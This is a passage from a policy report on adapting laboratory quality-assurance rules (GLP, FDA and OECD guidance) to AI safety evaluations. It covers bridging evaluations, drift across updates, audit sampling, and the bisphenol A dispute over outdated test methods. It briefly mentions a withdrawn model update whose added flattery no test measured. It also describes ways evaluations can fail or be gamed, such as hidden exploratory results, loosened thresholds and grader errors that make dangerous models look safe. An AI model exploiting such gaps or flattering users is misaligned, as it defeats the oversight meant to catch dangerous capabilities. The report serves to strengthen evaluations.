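The EU code is the most specific of the four. It lists further training, access to additional tools and more computing per answer as examples of changes that may call for an updated assessment. It also lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has fully assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the assessed one on suitable lightweight benchmarks and have no known difference that could be expected to increase the risk. This is close to a bridging evaluation combined with an argument for equivalence.

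### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices can get FDA's agreement to changes before they make them. In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If a change stays within the plan and passes its tests, the company can make it without a new application.

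Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software every three months on new images, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could not release an update under the plan if it found only 94%. Detecting tumours as well would be a new use outside the plan, so the company would normally have to apply again.

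A general-purpose model has no single intended use to limit what such a plan covers. The X-ray company also knows the right answer for each test image, while an AI developer is often looking for abilities or habits it has not thought to test. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o would have passed a plan based on the company's tests at the time, because none of them measured flattery. A developer planning a further round of training can list the tests to run, but can't describe the resulting change as narrowly as the X-ray company can.

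AI also has nobody in FDA's position, so a developer would write its own plan and could loosen a limit in the week it wanted to release a model. As a partial remedy, the developer could follow GLP's treatment of protocols by signing the plan before it sees any results and giving the quality assurance unit a dated reason for every later amendment. This would leave evidence of a bad amendment but would not prevent it.

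The analogy works better for parts of the system with a narrow task. A safety filter that decides whether a request concerns a biological weapon is a classifier, much like the X-ray software. Its developer can collect labelled requests, set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, and retrain the filter every week under the same plan.

### Small changes that add up

A developer that compares each update only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. The August system card contains a possible example, a test that scores how often a model responds safely to images and text involving hate, with 1 as the best score. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.998, the original GPT-5.5 Instant 0.997, its May and June updates 0.994 and 0.992, and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.986. The share of unsafe responses rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 1.4% for Sol, although no single step added more than 0.6 percentage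 points. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant on its image tests.

This pattern might be due to chance. Five random scores would fall into exactly this order once in 120 times, and the card has 15 tests with scores for all five versions, so the chance of at least one such run was roughly 12%. The test also uses deliberately difficult cases and leaves out the filters that protect real users. But a developer would need to look at the whole series to notice the pattern.

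The simplest protection against small increases adding up is to compare every update with the last version that went through the full set of pivotal evaluations. If a developer allows each update to score three points higher than the previous version on a dangerous ability, the score could rise by 15 points over five updates without breaking the rule. Comparing with the last fully evaluated version limits the total rise to three points.

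The developer has to choose the reference model in advance, because once the results are known it is too easy to pick one that makes the new model look good. On disallowed sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914, which was better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant (0.836) but worse than the May update (0.989). OpenAI compared Sol with the June update (0.970) and reported the decline.

A fixed reference still covers only the abilities that the bridging evaluation measures, so results from the full set of evaluations should also expire after a certain time. Before it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Anthropic required a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of improvements in training and prompting had accumulated. Under the EU code, signatories generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Six months seems a reasonable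 maximum for changes to a model already on sale, though a developer whose models improve quickly might choose three.

Changes can also interact, as reasoning effort and harness did for Astra. A developer that tests a new tool one week and a longer memory the next may never test an agent that has both. Each bridging evaluation should therefore use the complete system that users will get, rather than the old system with a single change.

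### Three classes of change

A developer could sort its changes as follows. If it is unsure which class applies, it should choose the more demanding one.

| Class | Typical changes | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of pivotal evaluations | New base model; long or unusual further training; first release of a model's weights; failed bridging evaluation; expiry of the last full set | Run every pivotal evaluation on the release candidate |
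| Bridging evaluation | Further training of an evaluated model; new tool or memory; more computing per answer; new agent software; replaced or loosened filter | Run preselected tests on the complete system and compare the results with the fixed reference |
| Record only | Interface and billing changes; return to a configuration that evaluators have already tested; stricter setting of an existing filter | Update the record, with a reason and a named person responsible |

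A new base model is the easiest case, since no earlier result describes it. The developer may be tempted to exempt a smaller model in the same family. That is reasonable if the smaller model scores lower on the relevant tests, but its size alone doesn't guarantee this. In August, Luna scored slightly higher than the larger Sol on one of OpenAI's biology tests. (The scoring counted refusals as correct answers, so Luna may simply have refused more often.)

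A further round of reinforcement learning normally needs a bridging evaluation, but it needs the full set of evaluations if the training is long or targets a new skill, such as running laboratory equipment. The August update to GPT-5.6 would probably have needed a bridging evaluation. OpenAI's work on biology went beyond what the table requires. To meet the requirements for hacking, the company would have had to run a few unsaturated tests on the final weights. For self-improvement, it would have had to choose the tests in advance and publish their names.

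Adding a tool doesn't change the fingerprint of the weights, so a developer that tracked only weights would miss the change. If the tool runs code, evaluators should repeat the hacking and biology tasks where code might help. If the tool lets an agent make purchases, evaluators may have no earlier result to compare with. The developer then needs a new pivotal evaluation of that risk, for example testing whether a malicious website could trick the agent into spending money. It need not repeat the virology questions if the tool doesn't affect them.

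How much re-evaluation a changed filter needs depends on which results relied on it. Evaluations of what the model can do without its filters remain valid, but results about how well the whole system resists misuse may not. If the developer replaces or loosens the filter, evaluators should repeat the attacks that the old one blocked. A stricter threshold on the same filter needs only an entry in the record and a quick check that the filter is running, so a developer that discovers a new attack can tighten the filter the same day.

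## Arranging quality assurance for short release cycles

Regulators wrote GLP mainly for long toxicity studies, but laboratories also run tests that take a few days and repeat them for one chemical after another. FDA relaxed its rule in 1987, partly to make such repeated testing easier. OECD later published guidance on short studies and on risk-based inspection. An AI developer that runs the same evaluations on a new model every few weeks can use much of the relaxed rule and the OECD guidance.

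### The changes FDA made in 1987

The 1987 amendments let a laboratory put several experiments under one "umbrella" protocol. It can test many substances at the same time by a common procedure, such as a test for genetic mutations, or run a battery of studies of one substance in several test systems. One commenter feared that laboratories would write protocols too short to ensure good data, or so long that nobody could keep track of changes to them. FDA conceded that a long protocol might be harder to manage, but expected it to be more efficient than several closely related protocols. An umbrella protocol still has to state the objectives and all the methods.

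In 1987 the agency also dropped its fixed inspection timetable, which had required the quality assurance unit to inspect each phase of a study at least once, and every three months if the study lasted more than six months. The unit now sets its own intervals, as long as they are adequate to protect the study's integrity. It must still inspect every study at least once while the work is in progress, however short the study is, and cover all the phases over a series of studies. For four similar tests with four phases each, the new rule could allow as few as four phase inspections instead of at least 16, with the inspector watching a different phase in each test.

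FDA expected the remaining inspections to be better. It argued that a thorough look at one process, including its staff, equipment, procedures and raw data, achieves more than a superficial look at the same phase in study after study.

The agency also had evidence that most laboratories were behaving well. In its 1984 proposal for the amendments, FDA reported on 710 laboratory inspections it had evaluated by the end of fiscal year 1982. It found few or no substantial deviations from GLP in 72% of the inspection reports, deviations that the laboratory could correct voluntarily in 23%, and major deviations in 4%. FDA concluded that the serious problems of the mid-1970s had been exceptions. But most of these laboratories were working under the stricter rule or preparing for it, so the figures don't show how laboratories would behave under a lighter one.

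An AI developer has no such record. It should probably start with something like the old timetable, inspecting every phase of each pivotal evaluation for its first few models, and inspect less once inspectors stop finding serious faults.

The amendments also gave laboratories more time to analyse the test article. They can postpone full characterisation until early toxicology studies suggest that the product may reach the market, and can check its stability during the study instead of beforehand. Similarly, a developer could skip the full configuration record for exploratory tests of a checkpoint it will never release. The developer would gain much less than a laboratory does, because software can save a model's settings in seconds.

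FDA refused some requests for further relief. Four commenters asked it to stop requiring an inspection of each study, arguing that inspecting many short studies took a lot of effort for little benefit. The agency replied that only vigorous inspection of each study would detect problems in time. It also dropped its own plan to end the quality assurance unit's routine status reports. Commenters had persuaded it that managers need these reports to know that the unit is working, even when the reports contain nothing remarkable.

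### Short studies and inspection by risk

OECD's *The Application of the GLP Principles to Short Term Studies* (1999) allows a quality assurance unit to cover each type of short study with process-based inspections instead of inspecting every study during its experimental phase. How often the unit inspects depends on the number, frequency and complexity of the studies. If it relies on these inspections, its statement in the final report must make clear that it inspected the procedure, not that particular study.

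OECD member countries could not agree on an exact definition of a short study, so the OECD settled for studies of short duration that rely on common, routine techniques. It suggests considering how long the critical phases last, how often the laboratory does such studies, how complex the test system is and how familiar staff are with the work. For physical and chemical tests, such as finding a melting point, "short" normally means no more than a working week.

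An automated set of virology questions that a developer has already run on ten models would fit this description. A new hacking evaluation wouldn't, even if it took only an afternoon, because nobody has run it often enough for it to be routine.

Under OECD's 2022 guidance on quality assurance, the quality assurance unit can decide how often to inspect based on risk. The unit considers how likely a problem is, whether anyone would notice it and how badly it would affect the study. For example, a laboratory that identifies specimen tubes by hand could have a second person check them, which makes errors easier to detect, or use a barcode reader, which makes errors rarer. The unit could then spend less time on that step, but could not ignore it.

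A simple activity can be riskier than a complicated one. OECD recommends inspecting a new or rare activity in every study, even if it is simple, until staff have shown they can do it reliably. A complicated activity that has rarely gone wrong may need fewer inspections. AI evaluators should therefore expect the most inspections just after they adopt a new tool or grading method, which is also when they are likely to be busiest.

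Authorities still disagree about whether process-based inspections can replace inspections of individual studies. OECD notes that some national programmes do not accept this and require the quality assurance unit to inspect part of the experimental work of every study. No authority imposes either rule on AI evaluations. A developer has few enough pivotal evaluations to inspect each one, and can limit process-based inspections to automated tests that it repeats after small updates.

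### A routine for successive models

A developer could combine these rules as follows. The monthly and six-monthly intervals are only suggestions.

| When | Evaluators | Quality assurance unit |
|---|---|---|
| Before a model arrives | Write a standing protocol for each kind of pivotal evaluation | Check it, and recheck it every six months |
| Monthly, and after any major change to the pipeline | Log changes to the shared software | Inspect the pipeline |
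| When a model arrives | Sign a short supplement that identifies it | Check the supplement before the first run |
| During the evaluations | Run and grade the tasks | Watch selected steps |
| Before the release decision | Draft the reports | Audit every report |
| After a later change to the model | Add supplements to the protocol and report | Check both |

OECD's standing protocol lets a laboratory write a general plan for a type of short study and add a supplement for each new study. The supplement needs only the study director's dated signature. The quality assurance unit checks every supplement but may check the general plan periodically. A standing protocol suits successive AI models better than FDA's umbrella protocol, which covers substances that a laboratory tests at the same time. OpenAI could have put GPT-6 Sol and Luna under one umbrella protocol because it released them on the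 same day, but GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later and would have needed a supplement.

For the biology evaluation, the supplement might be a single page giving the configuration record, the comparison model, the responsible evaluator's name and the planned dates. Any change to the grading rules or to the score that triggers stronger safeguards should go in an amendment to the standing protocol that gives the reason, because a busy reader could easily overlook a new threshold on a routine form. FDA estimates that a new protocol takes about 33 staff hours, so a supplement that took two hours would save about 31.

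The pipeline is the shared software and procedures that evaluators use to load tasks, run the model, grade its answers and store the results. Inspecting it once covers work common to many evaluations, but a fault in it can spoil them all. OECD therefore asks the quality assurance unit to report significant findings about a process to every study director whose study includes it.

Good records limit the damage from such a fault. FDA found that laboratories' equipment records could show exactly when an instrument had malfunctioned, so the agency could disregard that instrument's data and keep the rest of the study. Likewise, a developer that logs which version of the grading model marked each answer can regrade only the answers that a faulty version marked.

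The quality assurance unit should inspect the pipeline every month and whenever engineers replace the grader or the software that runs the tasks. OpenAI's releases have been 34 days apart on average, so with monthly inspections alone, a fault that appeared the day after an inspection could affect every evaluation of one model.

Besides inspecting the pipeline, the unit should watch a critical step in every pivotal evaluation and in a sample of the smaller ones. The sample should always include evaluations that use a new method, involve an unusual kind of model or previously gave a score close to a threshold. The unit should choose the rest of the sample at random so that evaluators can't predict which evaluations it will watch.

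Every report that managers use for a release decision needs an audit, but the auditors need not read every transcript. If a study produces a lot of raw data, OECD allows the quality assurance unit to check a sample, provided it has rules for selecting the sample and for what to do when it finds errors. A sample can expose an unreliable grader but is likely to miss rare mistakes. If auditors check a random 30 of 300 graded answers, and the grader marked 15 of the 300 wrongly, they have about an 80% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. If the grader marked only three wrongly, the chance falls to 27%.

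Marking a correct answer wrong makes a dangerous model look safer, so the auditors should check extra answers that the grader marked wrong. They should read all the answers if changing a few grades could push the score over a threshold.

If the developer later adds a tool or trains the model further, the bridging evaluation can be a supplement to the existing protocol and report. The quality assurance unit checks the supplement and signs a new statement, as OECD requires when a laboratory adds to a finished report. Changes that only need an entry in the configuration record don't need a supplement.

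### What software can record and what people must judge

GLP already has rules for automated records. FDA accepts magnetic media as raw data, and corrections to automated entries must leave the original legible, just as on paper. A developer's logs could meet this standard if nobody can edit them without leaving a trace.

FDA treats retyped data differently. Three commenters asked it to accept a verified computer copy in place of handwritten data, and it refused because the people who type in data often don't know how the laboratory collected them and may misunderstand the notes. If an expert grades answers on paper and an assistant enters the grades in a spreadsheet, the developer should keep the paper. It would be simpler for the expert to enter the grades directly.

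The expert's rough notes are less important. The FDA doesn't count a pathologist's working notes as raw data, because they change as the diagnosis develops and because a second pathologist can check the signed report against the stored tissue. Similarly, a second biologist can check signed grades against the transcripts.

Software can take over much of the routine work, but each task leaves something for a person to decide.

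| Task | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the model | Save the fingerprint and settings | Decide whether this is the system users will get |
| Control versions | Store every version of the tasks, prompts and code, with author and date | Decide whether a change needs an amendment |
| Follow the protocol | Flag runs whose settings differ from it | Judge whether the difference affects the conclusion |
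| Account for all runs | Count planned, finished and failed runs | Find out why runs failed |
| Check the report | Recalculate the scores | Judge whether the conclusions go beyond the results |

Automatic flags can detect only departures from the protocol. If the protocol contains the wrong system prompt, the software won't flag the runs that use it. The OECD treats routine checks like these as quality control, which is the study staff's job. The quality assurance unit may inspect less where quality control works well, but it still has to inspect the quality control itself. It should also check who has permission to alter the raw data and whether the log of alterations is complete.

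The OECD expects inspectors to be physically present and accepts video calls only in exceptional situations. Physical presence makes little sense for an automated evaluation, because an inspector in a server room would learn nothing about how the model answered. Live, read-only access to the logs would be more useful. But an inspector should visit in person when experts grade answers together or novices take part in a trial, because the logs won't show interactions such as one grader persuading another to change a mark.

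A second AI model could also read all the transcripts and flag unusual ones for the auditors. But Ryan Greenblatt says AI agents often got things wrong in the Hugging Face investigation, so a person should check the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest before signing anything.

### How much to test the evaluation software

Evaluation software can contain errors, but testing every part of it equally would take too long. FDA addresses a similar problem for medical device manufacturers in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that replaced a September 2025 version. The guidance covers software that manufacturers use to make devices or manage quality, including AI tools, but not the software inside a device. It therefore applies to AI evaluations only by analogy.

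FDA recommends considering each function of the software separately. The manufacturer identifies what the function is for and which failures are reasonably foreseeable, even if unlikely. If a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, the function has a high process risk, and the manufacturer should collect more evidence that it works. In one example, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The process risk is high if the software also checks the materials before use, but not if a qualified person checks them.

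The same program can therefore need very different amounts of testing depending on its use. A manufacturer that only types temperature readings into a commercial spreadsheet may need to do little more than check the vendor and install the software correctly. If it writes a formula that uses those readings to judge whether a curing process is working, FDA says it might need to validate the formula.

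A developer could classify its evaluation software along these lines:

| Function | Foreseeable failure | Process risk | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading model with no human review | Marks correct answers wrong | High | Compare with expert grades |
| Software that runs the model's tools | A tool crashes and the run counts as the model's failure | High | Run tasks with known solutions |
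| Calculation of the final score | Leaves out some runs | High | Recalculate from the transcripts with separate code |
| Progress display | Shows old figures | Not high | Try it out briefly |
| Scheduler | Starts a run late | Not high | Try it out briefly |

Tool crashes need particular attention because they can make a model look safer than it is. If the tool for running code fails in 20 of 100 hacking attempts, the model may score poorly on those attempts however skilled it is. Evaluators should count these runs separately and repeat them.

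The developer can save time on functions without a high process risk by using unscripted testing, in which testers don't follow written instructions. FDA lists several forms, including "error guessing", where testers use their knowledge of past failures to decide what to try. An engineer who remembers that the scheduler once failed when two jobs started together could test that case in a few minutes.

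The guidance also separates changes by their possible effect on safety. For certain high-risk devices, FDA generally expects the manufacturer's annual report to list changes to software that only tracks the workflow. If the software automatically controls a critical temperature or pressure, the manufacturer may have to notify the agency 30 days before changing it. By analogy, a developer could log changes to its progress display and review them later, but should test a new grading prompt before the next pivotal evaluation.

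A grading model is harder to validate than most factory software. Engineers can check a temperature sensor against an accurate thermometer, but two biologists may disagree about whether a model's plan would work. The developer should first measure how often its experts agree. If they agree on 85% of answers, the developer can't reasonably require the grading model to match one of them on 95%.

### Reviews that do not follow releases

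The routine above repeats for each model or change. Several other forms of assurance run on a different schedule, and each can miss something between reviews.

| Arrangement | What starts a review | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's periodic risk reports | The reporting schedule | Models and tools released after the report |
| Annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 | The yearly schedule | A faulty evaluation until long after the release |
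| Embedded evaluators | Their own work inside the company | Matters they lack the time or permission to examine |
| Updated safety cases | A change that someone considers relevant | Changes whose importance nobody notices |

A periodic risk report can cover a developer's models and safeguards together, so it can catch a gradual trend that looks harmless in any one release. But it can go out of date before the next report. A developer that released models as often as OpenAI and reported every six months would release about five between reports, three of them main models. Smaller changes can matter just as much. A report completed in mid-September 2026 would have missed everything OpenAI's agents gained that autumn, including the ability to make purchases, unless the company updated it.

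Annual audits leave a longer gap between a fault and its discovery. If faults arose evenly through the year, the average fault would be six months old when the audit took place, and the developer might already have replaced the model. An annual audit is better suited to things that change slowly, such as whether the quality assurance unit is independent and whether managers act on its findings. It can't replace the audit of each report. Similarly, the OECD does not let laboratories count an authority's inspections as part of their own internal programme.

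In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let embedded evaluators into their companies. These evaluators don't have to wait for a review date, so they may notice a problem on the day it arises. But Apollo's six evaluators can't follow every team at OpenAI. They could be examining a training run while another team loosens a safety filter. They could also miss a wrong score in an evaluation report unless someone has agreed to trace the scores back to the transcripts.

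A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer can keep it current by revising it whenever the system changes, but only if someone realises that the change affects the argument. For example, the case might rely on a filter that blocks nearly all dangerous requests typed in English, and another team might add voice input in 40 languages without knowing that the safety case exists. The developer could reduce the risk of missing such a change by linking each claim to the components it depends on, so that a change to the filter or the input software alerts the people who maintain the case.

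A developer with frequent releases needs an audit of each pivotal report whichever of these arrangements it adopts, because none of them reliably checks a score before managers use it. An annual audit would be the most useful addition if the developer is worried about the independence of its quality assurance unit. Embedded evaluators would help more if its main worry is what happens during training.

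### How the lighter routine can fail

Evaluators may follow a standing protocol perfectly for a year while the models outgrow its tasks, as happened with OpenAI's short hacking challenges. Each supplement would be in order, and the quality assurance unit would have no deviation to report. An expiry date would force the developer to review the protocol. Supplements can also accumulate until nobody knows which instructions apply, a problem close to the one the commenter on umbrella protocols feared. If evaluators write the same exception into three supplements in a row, they should rewrite the protocol.

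If the quality assurance unit inspects a random fifth of the evaluations, it has an 80% chance of missing the one that decides a release. Inspecting every pivotal evaluation avoids this, but only if the developer labels its evaluations honestly. An evaluator might get an alarming result in an "exploratory" test, change the prompt and report only the less alarming result from the pivotal evaluation, so the unit would never see the first result. The developer could make this harder by also listing exploratory tests of dangerous abilities on the master schedule, without applying the full GLP requirements to them.

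The quality assurance unit may also be too small to resist pressure. Borrowing evaluators before a big release would help, and FDA lets trained staff inspect studies they don't work on. But evaluators who inspect one another's work may be lenient, and they all face the same launch date. OECD requires at least one person, who can be part-time, to coordinate quality assurance, and it forbids any line of authority between inspectors and the people they inspect.

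A GLP quality assurance unit cannot stop a release, but it can refuse to sign its statement. OECD recommends that it sign only if the evidence supports the study director's claim to have followed GLP. Refusing has little effect if managers can proceed with an unsigned report without explaining why. The developer should require a named executive to explain each such decision in writing and should show these explanations to its outside auditors. It should also track how long the unit spends on each audit, because reports that are all signed the day they arrive probably weren't properly audited.

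## Keeping evaluation methods open to change

Once evaluators have an approved protocol and trained staff, they can test each new model with little extra work and compare its score with earlier ones. Replacing the test means repeating the set-up work and losing that comparison. An evaluator who suspects that the test no longer measures the risk therefore has to argue for more work, often just before a launch, against colleagues who can point to an approved procedure and a series of clean audits. The company could easily keep using the test long after it stopped being informative.

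Thresholds tied to specific tests also make those tests harder to replace. OpenAI uses scores on three particular tests to help decide whether a model has reached the Critical level in biology. A better test would need a new threshold, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the company had made the change to measure the risk better or to help a model pass. An honest developer might keep a poor test to avoid suspicion.

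### Why companies keep to approved methods

GLP governs how a laboratory conducts a study and leaves the choice of method to its scientists. A laboratory could follow GLP while using a test invented last month, as long as the protocol described it. Rochelle Tyl, who directed GLP studies at the research institute RTI International, writes in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) that laboratories can also go beyond the official test guidelines and take extra measurements.

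The GLP rule lets companies choose their test methods, but regulators' preference for studies that combine GLP with official guidelines discourages companies from using that freedom. Becker, Janus and colleagues (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, explain that a typical GLP safety study must follow the agency's test guidelines and measure end points (the things a study measures, such as the weight of an organ) that regulators consider validated. They offer this as a reason to give GLP studies more weight. It also gives a company a reason to choose an old test over a better new one, since the company knows which result the regulator will trust.

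### The dispute over bisphenol A

The argument over bisphenol A (BPA) shows this preference in practice. Manufacturers use BPA, which weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen, in hard plastics and the coatings of food containers, and small amounts get into food. By 2008 FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had concluded that normal exposure was safe, relying mainly on two industry-funded GLP studies that Tyl had directed, one in rats and one in mice. Hundreds of studies from university and government laboratories had reported effects at much lower doses, but few of them followed GLP. According to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure*, which is critical of the agencies, they left out nearly 1,000 studies despite having promised to use all the available data.

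*Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, a paper by 36 scientists, argues that the agencies were rewarding outdated methods. Tyl's team mainly weighed organs, examined tissue under a microscope and recorded milestones such as the onset of puberty, methods the paper dates to the 1950s. It cites prostate research in which standard staining showed no effect from low doses of BPA, but antibodies that mark particular cells revealed abnormal growth. Tyl's studies also left out tests of the brain and behaviour, the largest area of low-dose research.

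Tyl answered that laboratories still use the older measurements because they are sensitive and scientists know how they relate to actual harm. She also pointed out that nervous system tests have separate guidelines.

The two sides also disagreed about the positive control, a group of animals that receives a substance known to cause the effect. If that group shows no effect, the experiment probably can't detect it. Tyl's mice received oestradiol, a natural oestrogen, in their feed. The critics thought the dose was far too high, and took this to mean that the animals or methods were too insensitive to detect the effects of a weaker substance such as BPA. Tyl replied that her laboratory had seen some effects at a tenth of that concentration. She added that animals need more of a hormone when they eat it gradually than when they receive it by other routes, and that none of the critics' comparisons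 involved oestradiol given by mouth.

An AI evaluation can have a positive control too. Evaluators could run a hacking test on a model already known to be able to hack. If that model fails, the test may be faulty.

A dispute about the mice's ages reflects worse on GLP. The critics said the untreated males' prostates were suspiciously heavy, at over 70 mg compared with about 40 mg elsewhere. Tyl explained that prostates grow with age. But Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) noted in *Good Laboratory Practices* that her paper gave the mice's age as about 14 weeks, while she had told one hearing six months and another five. She later calculated 16 to 19 weeks from the dates of mating and birth. GLP's records presumably made that correction possible, but they hadn't prevented the journal article from giving the wrong age.

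Newer methods had their own problems. Frederick vom Saal, one of the critics, ran the laboratory that had reported enlarged prostates in mice exposed to low doses of BPA before birth. That study used six or seven males per group, and two larger studies failed to reproduce the result. The critics dismissed both because their positive control, a synthetic oestrogen, had no effect either. Tyl countered that nobody had reproduced that substance's effect at such a low dose, so the lack of an effect proved little. The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same failed control, and better records would not have settled the disagreement.

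The effect of GLP is hard to separate from the effect of funding. In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) report that more than 200 government-funded studies had found effects at low doses, while no industry-funded study had. Industry studies tended to use GLP and official guidelines, and university studies tended to use neither, so these counts can't show whether funding, GLP or the guidelines made the difference. None of the main participants was neutral. Tyl and vom Saal were each defending their own work, and Becker and colleagues worked for trade associations.

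The two sides still agreed on more than their tone suggests. The critics wanted to keep GLP for industry-funded studies, and Becker and colleagues accepted that regulators shouldn't exclude a study merely because it didn't follow GLP. They disagreed about how much extra weight GLP should carry. Becker and colleagues emphasised that regulators can inspect a GLP study's raw data, which journal reviewers rarely see, while the critics cared more about whether independent scientists could repeat the finding.

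Tyl's account also bears on the freezing objection, because it shows that test guidelines do change. Laboratories first work out the details of a new test, then several of them run it on known chemicals under code names, and experts and the public comment on a draft guideline. Revised guidelines for studies over two generations of animals gained several end points in this way, including sperm measurements and counts of immature egg follicles. Tyl says virtually all the new end points began in exploratory research.

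Test methods can change very slowly. In 1996 the US Congress ordered new tests for chemicals that disrupt hormones, and the Environmental Protection Agency was supposed to have them validated by 2000. It did not announce a set of test procedures until 2009, and Myers and colleagues considered even those inadequate. The delay came from validating the tests and getting them accepted. GLP would have allowed a laboratory to use them at any time.

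### CLARITY-BPA

US government agencies tried to resolve the dispute with a joint programme, the Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights on BPA Toxicity (CLARITY-BPA). Its core was a two-year GLP study in rats at an FDA laboratory. Thirteen university projects (14 in later accounts) received animals, tissue or blood from littermates of the core study's rats (Heindel, Newbold and colleagues, 2015, *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update*). The National Toxicology Program, the federal body that oversaw the work, wanted to know whether unconventional end points would reveal toxicity that guideline end points missed.

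The design dealt with many of the earlier complaints. Rats received one of five daily doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, or one of two doses of a synthetic oestrogen as a positive control. The university researchers helped choose the oestrogen doses, which were a tenth of those in a preceding 90-day study. Some rats received BPA throughout life and others only until weaning. The laboratory used soy-free feed, because plant oestrogens might hide an effect, and checked food, water, bedding and cages for stray BPA. According to the National Toxicology Program's *CLARITY-BPA Program*, the university researchers did not know which samples came from treated animals.

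The core study found little at low doses. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer, 2025) quotes its conclusion that differences below the top dose did not increase with dose or follow a consistent pattern. At the top dose, changes in the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland "may be treatment-related". The higher dose of synthetic oestrogen had clear effects in females, so the study could detect at least those effects.

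The university projects found many more effects. *CLARITY‐BPA academic laboratory studies identify consistent low‐dose Bisphenol A effects* reports significant effects across several organ systems and doses. Some did not grow steadily with the dose. The critics regard this pattern as typical of hormones, while others often take it as a sign of chance. Both readings are reasonable for an isolated result. If researchers make 200 comparisons where BPA has no effect, they should expect about ten significant differences at the usual 5% level.

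People's conclusions from CLARITY-BPA largely matched the positions they already held. The American Chemistry Council's *U.S. National Toxicology Program Releases Final Report On CLARITY Core Study* (2018) said that the core study strongly supported BPA's safety. *Flaws in design, execution and interpretation limit CLARITY-BPA's value for risk assessments* (2018) rejected the study as a basis for that conclusion. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* pointed to effects at the lowest dose in both parts of the programme, whereas *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* found no consistent low-dose effects on oestrogen-sensitive end points in the core study.

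One set of ovary weights shows why agreement was so difficult. Among rats dosed only until weaning, ovaries averaged 136 mg at the top dose and 157 mg in the untreated group. Among rats dosed for life, both groups averaged 140 mg. Badding and colleagues argue that the 157 mg group was unusually heavy and that BPA probably didn't cause the difference. They may be right, since the rats dosed for longer showed no difference. But the same high-dose rats also had more ovarian cysts, which the synthetic oestrogen caused too. Badding and colleagues accept that BPA might have caused the cysts but don't consider them harmful. Two of the three work for a consulting firm and the third works for the chemical company Covestro.

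Regulators still disagree widely about how much BPA is safe. EFSA re-evaluated BPA in 2023, using both parts of CLARITY-BPA among its evidence, and cut the acceptable daily intake to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram. Badding and colleagues report that agencies in North America, Australia and Asia still regard current intakes, which they put below 500 nanograms per kilogram, as safe. The top of that range is 2,500 times EFSA's limit.

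CLARITY-BPA supports a limited version of the freezing objection. Both groups studied rats from the same litters, given the same doses, so differences in breed, feed or housing can't easily explain their different findings. The choice of what to measure and how to interpret it probably matters more. A regulator who looked only at guideline end points would have missed changes that the universities reported, although it is still unclear how many of those changes are real or harmful. The programme also showed that a GLP study and newer methods can use the same material.

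The study began in 2012, but the core results did not come out until 2018, and the combined report followed in 2021. Academics quoted in AgencyIQ's *EFSA’s novel BPA assessment approach defended amid national regulatory dissent* still recommend the programme as a model for bringing academic research into regulation. An AI developer could run a programme with the same structure much faster, because transcripts are easier to share than laboratory animals.

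### How regulators revise the rules

The GLP rule has changed little. FDA issued it in 1978 and relaxed parts of it in 1987, three years after proposing the changes. FDA next proposed a major revision in 2016, which would have made the rule stricter. BIO (2017), a trade association for biotechnology companies, supported updating the rule, noting that FDA had not substantially revised it since the late 1970s. But it objected that the proposal divided control of a study among managers, sponsors, contributing scientists and quality assurance staff, so that nobody would know who was ultimately accountable.

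FDA doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal, since its latest paperwork estimates still describe the existing rule. BIO commented on an earlier notice in 2011, so the revision has been under way for at least 15 years. A developer should avoid a system this hard to amend. But the slow pace has probably done less harm than it would have if the rule prescribed particular tests, because requirements to sign a protocol or keep raw data don't become obsolete when someone invents a better assay.

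A developer can divide its evaluation documents the same way. General procedures should cover records, signatures and independence, and should rarely need to change. Tasks, prompts and grading rules belong in separate protocols that evaluators can replace without rewriting the general procedures.

In March 2026 FDA published draft guidance on "new approach methodologies", which reduce or replace animal testing. PRIA's *FDA Guide Cuts Animal Testing for New Drugs* (2026), a commercial summary, explains that the draft sets out how to validate these methods and use their results in applications to test or sell drugs. FDA took comments until 18 May and encouraged companies to talk to its reviewers early. Early talks can help because few companies will pay for a new method if they expect the regulator to demand the old test as well. An AI developer could similarly ask its outside evaluators what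 evidence would persuade them to accept a replacement test before it needs one for a release.

### How quickly AI tests fail

AI tests can become useless in much less than the 13 years between Congress's order for hormone tests and the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 announcement. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that uses software to test whether a model's fixes work. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports on an audit, released by OpenAI in February 2026, of 138 problems that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

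That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84%. If the set had measured a dangerous ability and the threshold for stronger safeguards had been 85%, such a model might have stayed below it. Epoch AI has rated *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" since September.

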